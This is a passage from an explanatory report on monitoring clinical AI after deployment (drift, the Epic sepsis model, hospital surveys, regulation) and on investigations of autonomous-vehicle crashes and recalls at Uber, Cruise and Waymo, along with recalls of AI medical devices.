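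The hospital can detect changes in the inputs sooner because it doesn't need to know the diagnosis. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, explains that engineers often use shifts in a model's inputs or predictions as a substitute for accuracy when true outcomes are unavailable. The hospital could compare this week's image brightness, patients' ages and share of flagged scans with last month's. Such comparisons might also reveal a new laboratory test or a change in where patients come from.

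A change in a model's inputs may be harmless, and a model can become less accurate even if its inputs stay the same. For example, doctors might adopt a treatment that changes which patients deteriorate, although their test results on admission look the same. A shift in the inputs is therefore a good reason to check more cases, but it does not show that the model has failed.

### Late outcomes and successful treatment

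Some outcomes take much longer to appear than a bleed on a scan. MASAI's count of missed breast cancers, for example, took at least two years of follow-up. A hospital would often have a new version of the software before it had such results for the old one. Patients may also move away or change hospitals, and those who do may differ from those who return.

Treatment creates a stranger problem, because a useful warning can prevent the event it predicted. In an invented example, 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. A model flags 80 of them and also flags 120 other patients. Staff act on the alerts and prevent sepsis in 30 of the 80:

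| | If nobody acted on alerts | After staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 100 | 70 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 80 | 50 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 71% |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 40% | 25% |

The model's predictions are the same in both columns, but the model looks worse when early treatment succeeds. If engineers retrain it on these records, it may learn that patients like the 30 are at low risk. It would then stop flagging them, and staff might stop treating them early. According to El Arab and colleagues, Kim and colleagues showed that monitoring that accounts for this feedback could avoid harmful retraining.

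Sepsis alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Researchers often identify sepsis from hospital records by looking for antibiotics and tests for infection. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so a doubtful case may be recorded as sepsis because the model predicted it.

Shadow operation avoids both effects, but it is easiest before the tool goes live. Later, the hospital could withhold a small, random share of alerts and compare the outcomes, but this is hard to justify if staff believe the alerts save lives. A less intrusive method is to have doctors review a sample of records, without seeing the model's score, and judge whether each patient was already showing signs of infection when the model raised the alert. Their judgement does not depend on whether later treatment worked.

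### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a deployed clinical model involves the sepsis score that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. The researchers ignored any scores the model gave after doctors had begun treating the patient for sepsis.

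Epic's sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. AUC is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis above one without, so guessing would achieve 0.50. Epic's own fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but only 843 of these involved sepsis. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, about two-thirds of all cases. Many of the 843 alerts also added little to what staff already knew, because the patients received antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 patients with sepsis had both an alert and late or missing antibiotics, so the alerts could have led to earlier treatment in about 7% of sepsis cases.

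Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when sepsis began. Hospitals assign these codes to get paid, and the codes may not match what a doctor would have recognised at the bedside.

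Another suspected cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could raise its score because of their suspicion. A developer who counted that as a correct prediction would overstate how much warning the model gave. The model also applied the same fixed formula everywhere, although hospitals differ in their patients and in how they record care. In other external tests, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

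These causes do not require drift. The Michigan study does not show that the model ever performed better there, so the model may have performed poorly from the first day. A monitor that only compared each month with the previous one could have reported stable performance throughout. The same could have happened with an AI tool for diagnosing COVID-19 that Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Its AUC was above 0.95 on public data but about 0.70 in hospitals, where it stayed between 0.66 and 0.74 for 19 weeks. Hospitals therefore need to set a minimum acceptable performance as well as an alarm for change.

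Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it also predicts sepsis using a clinical definition based on signs of infection and failing organs.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version through 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems. All four had adjusted it to their own patients before switching it on. The old version kept running silently in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. To compare sites fairly, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases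 in the analysis:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version beat it at every site. But the table also shows why a hospital can't rely on another hospital's results. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model did better at sites where sepsis usually began early, often in the emergency department, and worse at specialist hospitals with more complicated patients.

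The last row concerns patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour, before the hospital had a blood count. Epic advises against using the score in that period, so the researchers left these patients out. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to 42% at Michigan and to 54% at Emory.

False alarms remained common. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. When the researchers simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, the number of alerts fell greatly, but most were still false.

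The comparison may make the new version look somewhat better than it is. Staff saw its alerts and could respond by ordering the antibiotics and tests that the researchers used to identify sepsis, but they did not see the old version's scores. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis at any site after the switch, so this effect was probably small. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

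By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version, according to Epic. The company said 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

Figures for how many US hospitals check their predictive AI after installing it differ widely. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports 79%, while Conteh and colleagues write that "only 58.1%" did so in 2024.

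Both figures come from the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey. Chang and colleagues' 79% combines hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models (58%) with those that evaluated some or a few (20%), and the one-point difference is due to rounding. Conteh and colleagues took their figure from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which does not specify how many models a hospital had to evaluate to be counted. The figure almost certainly covers only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models. The same paper's figures for accuracy and bias checks, 70.7% and 56.9%, also match the "all or most" figures in the government report.

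| What the figure counts | Share of hospitals with predictive AI |
|---|---|
| Evaluated at least a few models after installation | 79% |
| Evaluated all or most models after installation | 58% |
| Did not know | 18% |

Only about 3% therefore said they did no such evaluation. The 18% who did not know may be more worrying, because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Since 71% of hospitals had predictive AI, roughly 41% of all hospitals both had it and evaluated most or all of it.

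Even the lower figure probably overstates how much monitoring hospitals do. The question covered "evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that ran a single check in the first month could count the same as one that checked weekly. Hospitals also reported on themselves, and MedTech Dive, covering an analysis of the 2023 survey, notes that concern about biased algorithms could have led some to overstate their checks.

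Smaller hospitals were less likely to test models for accuracy and bias on their own patients, and they also take longer to collect enough cases. Responsibility can be unclear too. In 74% of hospitals with predictive AI, more than one group was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may notice more problems, but the hospital still needs to decide who can switch a tool off.

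### Pooling results in a registry

Hospitals can reach 69 cases sooner if they combine their records. Ten hospitals that each do 50 scans a day would together need a week, while one alone would need more than two months. The American College of Radiology, the professional body for US radiologists, runs a registry called Assess-AI for this purpose. Participating sites submit the AI's results with information about the scan and the patient, and the registry compares those results with the radiologists' reports. A site can track how often the two agree over time and compare itself with others using similar tools.

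A registry is best at finding faults that affect many sites, such as a bad software update. A local fault can disappear in the pooled figure. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at one of ten equally large hospitals, the average falls only to 89%. The registry therefore has to report each site separately, and a small site must wait until it has enough cases to detect a change. Comparing sites can still reveal a problem sooner, for example if all the sites with a particular scanner have unusually many false alarms.

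Agreement with the report is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a small bleed, the registry records agreement. If the radiologist misses a bleed that the AI flagged, the disagreement looks like a false alarm. Independent second readings of a random sample would show how often these errors occur. Without them, rising agreement could mean that the AI has improved or that radiologists have become more willing to accept its answers.

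### Updates approved in advance

When monitoring reveals a fault, the manufacturer may want to retrain the model. A significant change to an authorised device can require a new FDA submission, which discourages frequent updates. With a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve specified future changes together with the original device. It can then make those changes without another submission if it follows the plan.

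In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks and benefits. For the bleed detector, a plan might allow retraining on images from two new scanner models. It could require at least 90% sensitivity on each new model and no worse results than before on the old ones, using test images that the developers have not seen. If the new version fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change that gave the tool a new purpose, such as detecting tumours, would normally need a fresh submission.

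This approach suits foreseeable faults. It is less useful when monitoring uncovers an unexpected problem, because the plan may not include the change needed to fix it. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and Conteh and colleagues describe the plans as still in early implementation.

Updates also make monitoring harder. If a small hospital has collected 60 confirmed cases when a new version arrives, those cases are only indirect evidence about the new version. If the manufacturer updates the tool every month, the hospital may never collect 69 cases for any version. It can rerun a fixed set of old scans after each update to find sudden changes, but those scans will gradually become less like those of its current patients, so it also needs new cases.

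### Duties after sale

US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. These reports are poorly suited to detecting drift. If an AI's sensitivity to bleeds on scans falls from 90% to 80%, each extra miss looks like the earlier ones, so people may not think to report it. The reports also don't show how many scans the AI handled correctly.

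In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance that discussed how manufacturers could monitor AI devices after sale, and in September 2025 it asked for comments on ways to measure their performance in real use. Neither step covers the many predictive models in health records that are not on the FDA's device list. According to MedTech Dive, a separate federal rule that took effect in January 2025 covered some of them, requiring suppliers of health software to explain how they had validated predictive tools and tried to reduce bias. That information helps a hospital choose a model but does not show how the model is performing on the hospital's own wards.

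European rules put more emphasis on looking for problems. The main duties are these:

| Place | Duties after sale | What is new or still to come |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report serious harm and certain malfunctions | Draft FDA guidance on monitoring AI devices |
| Great Britain | Collect and review experience under a written plan, report serious incidents and look for trends | Stronger rules since June 2025 |
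| European Union | Similar plans, reviews and incident reports under the medical device rules | AI Act duties for high-risk systems, postponed to August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The AI Act requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. A hospital that uses the system must follow the instructions, monitor operation and retain the automatic logs it controls. These duties should make some of the necessary records easier to obtain, but the Act sets neither a minimum sensitivity nor a number of scans for hospitals to audit, so a small hospital could meet its duties and still take two years to notice that a tool had become worse.

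### Tools that write text

Generative tools are harder to monitor because there is no single correct output to compare with. Two summaries of the same patient can use different words and both be right. Another can be accurate in every sentence but omit an allergy. Counting differences from a reference text would penalise harmless differences in wording and might miss the omission.

A clinic that uses AI to draft visit notes could have clinicians compare a random sample with recordings of the visits. They would count invented facts, omissions and wrong details separately, and grade each by the harm it could do. The clinic would need to keep some recordings, with patients' consent, until the audit is complete. Reviewers would also need clear rules, because they may disagree about whether an omission matters.

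Serious errors may be too rare for a small audit to detect an increase in them. Suppose one note in 200 contains a serious error and an update doubles the rate to one in 100. By the same formula as for the bleed detector, the clinic would need to review about 1,600 notes to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At 20 notes a week, that would take about a year and a half.

Doctors' corrections to the drafts are another source of information, and they take less work to collect. If doctors suddenly start rewriting the medication section, something has probably changed. But a fall in corrections may mean either that the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them carefully. To tell which, the clinic could compare the corrections with what its reviewers find in the same notes.

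A second language model could check every draft, which would make the sample much larger. The clinic would first have to measure how many serious errors the checker finds and how many correct notes it rejects. It would have to repeat that test whenever either model changed, because both might overlook the same omission. The supplier of a general model may update it without changing the product's name, so contracts should require notice of updates. A fixed set of recorded test visits can reveal large changes, but the clinic should run each recording several times, because it may produce a good note one time and a bad one the next.

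Evidence from live use is scarce. The radiology studies that El Arab and colleagues reviewed tested language models before deployment. In one, a model sometimes reasoned correctly but reached the wrong conclusion. In another, assistance with brain scans improved doctors' average accuracy and speed but also led them to change some correct answers to wrong ones. To find such changes in a working hospital, reviewers would need a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer, which hospitals do not normally keep.

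## Investigations of accidents and recalls

Accident investigators start from a single failure and work out why each safeguard failed to stop it. Their reports cannot give failure rates, but they can reveal weaknesses in the safeguards around an AI component, which its accuracy figures don't measure.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not assign blame, had the car's own data from the seconds before the impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

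| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
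| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path: an emergency, but no braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Warning sound and a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman crossing the road from about 350 feet away, early enough to respond, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It normally used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever it changed the object's classification, which it did repeatedly in her case. Without those positions, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was.

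The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber knew that people did this. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for such pedestrians, and operators told the investigators that they met them routinely.

Uber's engineers deliberately made the system wait one second before braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the system didn't warn the operator when the wait began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

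The system also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, with this limit in place, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 miles an hour, instead of 39, even if it had skipped the wait and started braking 1.2 seconds before impact. After the crash, Uber removed the wait and raised the limit fourfold.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said the systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below ten miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system could respond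 to pedestrians, so the real result might have been worse. Even so, the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

That left the operator to respond, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It gave her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

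Uber had weakened this last layer. About five months earlier, it had reduced the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Supervisors seldom checked video from inside the cars, although their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, which is the kind of repetitive work in which people stop paying attention.

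When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's braking switched on and limited the speed to 25 miles an hour. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the moment of the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber had corrected the faults behind this crash, but not that it had found other faults.

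### Cruise's car and its reports to regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Fortune (2024) reported that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, found three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car had failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of it had hit her and got its own position wrong.

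Pulling over caused much of the danger in this case, although it is usually a safeguard because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. The taxi was already safer once it had stopped, and it could safely move again only after confirming that nobody was underneath. A fallback action therefore needs its own hazard analysis, including what happens if the car has assessed the crash incorrectly.

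In early accounts to some regulators, Cruise said the car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not mention that it had dragged her. At meetings with officials, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging. Connection problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and the staff did not point it out, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise says the department's stated reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

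These details come from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise commissioned the review, so it is less independent than the NTSB's work. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Cruise's parent company, General Motors, was also a client of the firm, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. He also notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA.

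An official who saw only the first part of the video could reasonably have concluded that the car had handled someone else's crash well. The company holds the video and the software's records, so outsiders may misjudge what failed unless they get all of it.

### Waymo and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature could make a car waiting for a school bus move off to get out of the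 bus's way.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers traced the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more frequent. NHTSA opened an investigation that month after an incident in Georgia. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and declared a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. A software recall can consist of an update, so the cars did not have to go to a workshop. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations, issued over about seven weeks, and no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a test of 100,000 ordinary miles would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of producing one. Tests that deliberately included school buses would have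 been a much better way to find the fault before release.

Waymo said it had validated the fix and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents in November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Another incident in Austin, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

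The November correction may therefore have worked as intended but not been enough, because a wrong human answer could cause the same violation. The remote worker was supposed to help the car when it was uncertain, but instead overrode a safe decision. Waiting for a second opinion would have done little harm, since the car was empty.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Citations may not capture every violation, however. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film passing vehicles, but a car could pass a bus without cameras and not be cited.

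### Closed freeways and flooded roads

Waymo had a similar experience with roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to deal with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

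Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Unlike a tired human driver who misses a sign, cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same place. The nuclear regulators' warning about using one AI system at several reactors concerns this kind of shared fault.

Waymo updated all 3,871 affected vehicles in June and began returning to freeways on the 25th. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and slow the car when it might be in one. In November three Waymo cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state until Waymo could show that its corrections worked, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction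 zone incidents* (2026). Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

A company can also respond to a fault by narrowing the operational design domain. When Waymo found that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, it had no software remedy ready. NHTSA reports that Waymo instead tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and that all affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026. CBS News reports that Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. Tighter limits protect people only if a person or the car recognises in time that conditions are outside them.

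These incidents are compatible with Waymo's low overall crash rates, because a fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still repeat a dangerous mistake in one uncommon situation.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 AI medical devices, or 4.8%, had been recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 1.2 years. The final share will probably be higher, because faults in the newest devices had had little time to appear.

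Most of the recalled devices were for radiology and had come through the 510(k) route, but the same was true of most devices on the market, so this is not evidence that radiology or 510(k) devices are unusually risky. A lack of reported clinical testing may be linked to recalls. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices (30%) had a reported study of their clinical performance, compared with about half of all AI devices, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. If half of the 903 devices had such a study, the recall rate was about 2.9% for devices with one and 6.6% for those without.

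A clinical study might have exposed some of these faults before sale. But the groups' devices may also differ in age and type, and a manufacturer that skips clinical studies may be less careful in other ways. The comparison is a reason to ask for better evidence before authorisation, but it does not show how many recalls that evidence would prevent.

An AI device can be recalled for reasons other than an error by the AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts the causes that manufacturers gave into diagnostic or measurement errors, delayed or lost functions, physical hazards, biochemical hazards and changes after sale. A total of AI recalls could therefore include both a scanner with a faulty cable and a neural network that misses tumours. The study counts a recall once for each device it covers, so one fault in software shared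 by five devices would count five times.

### Why a wrong prediction often leaves no report

The FDA keeps reports of harm and malfunctions involving medical devices in a database called MAUDE. *Real-World Experience With the Angio-Seal Closure Device*, a study of a device without AI, explains that these reports can help show how a device fails but not how often, because they depend on clinicians to report events. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* argues that the system suits AI even less well, because AI devices can change after sale and regulators need to know about problems that don't fit the traditional definition of an adverse event.

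Suppose an AI tool and a radiologist both miss a small tumour on a scan. When another doctor finds the cancer a year later, staff may attribute the miss to human error or conclude that the tumour was too small to notice. They may have no record of what the AI displayed, and even if they do, a single miss does not look like a malfunction. If the radiologist had spotted the tumour, the AI's mistake would not have harmed the patient and would probably have gone unreported.

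Most errors can go unreported in this way. For example, a tool might give 1,000 wrong results, of which clinicians correct 900 and another 80 do no harm. Of the 20 that harm a patient, staff trace five to the software and report two to the FDA. If clinicians then become less careful and correct only 800, the number of patients harmed doubles to 40, but the FDA receives four reports instead of two, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

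Researchers found the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis model by comparing its scores with thousands of patients' records. A lack of incident reports about a predictive tool is therefore very weak evidence that it works. Reports are more useful for visible failures, such as software that stops running or attaches a result to the wrong patient.

### Why plants, railways and aircraft are harder to judge

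These cases come from cars and medical devices partly because US regulators publish recalls of both. A car crash also happens at a known moment, and the car may have recorded what its software detected. The role of a learned component in an industrial accident can be much less obvious. If a model overestimates the thickness of a corroding pipe and the pipe bursts months later, an investigator might blame corrosion or poor inspection without examining the model.

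A shortage of published industrial cases would therefore not show that learned components are safe in plants. It could mean that these components have caused few accidents, that investigators have not identified their role in accidents, or that few plants give AI enough authority to cause one. Well-documented failures of ordinary automation cannot substitute for such cases. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are highly relevant to the analysis of requirements and faulty sensors, but the flight-control software involved had not learned its behaviour from data.

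Investigators could reduce this uncertainty by routinely recording whether any learned component influenced a decision before the accident, which version was running and what it displayed. Plants would have to keep these records during normal operation, because they may be impossible to reconstruct after an accident.

### What the hazard lists leave out

The safety case for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, lists two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason, while the German driverless-train project works from a list of known AI weaknesses. Lists like these would probably include the unstable classification in Tempe. The other causes in the road cases lie mostly outside the learned component:

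| Cause | Example | What a safety case would have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers left a foreseeable situation out of the design | People crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe | Whether the requirements match what operators meet on the road |
| Engineers weakened or removed a protective layer | Delayed braking and disabled Volvo braking in Tempe | What protection remains in each operating mode |
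| A normally safe action was dangerous | Cruise's car pulling over, Waymo's cars making way for a bus | The hazards of each fallback and courtesy rule |
| The human fallback failed | The operator in Tempe, the remote worker in Austin | How often people fail under realistic conditions |
| The correction did not cover every way to fail | School buses, possibly freeway closures | Whether the violations stop, as well as whether the known fault has gone |

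The list comes from a few well-documented cases, so it does not show which causes are most common. But it supports Bloomfield and Rushby's view that a developer can verify a component carefully and still overlook the main danger. Like the driver in SMIRK's safety case, the operator in Tempe was responsible for braking when the system missed a pedestrian.

Uber's one-second wait was meant to prevent needless braking, the second hazard on SMIRK's list, but it made the first hazard worse. A team can therefore list both hazards and still get the design wrong if it doesn't work out how much a measure against one increases the other.
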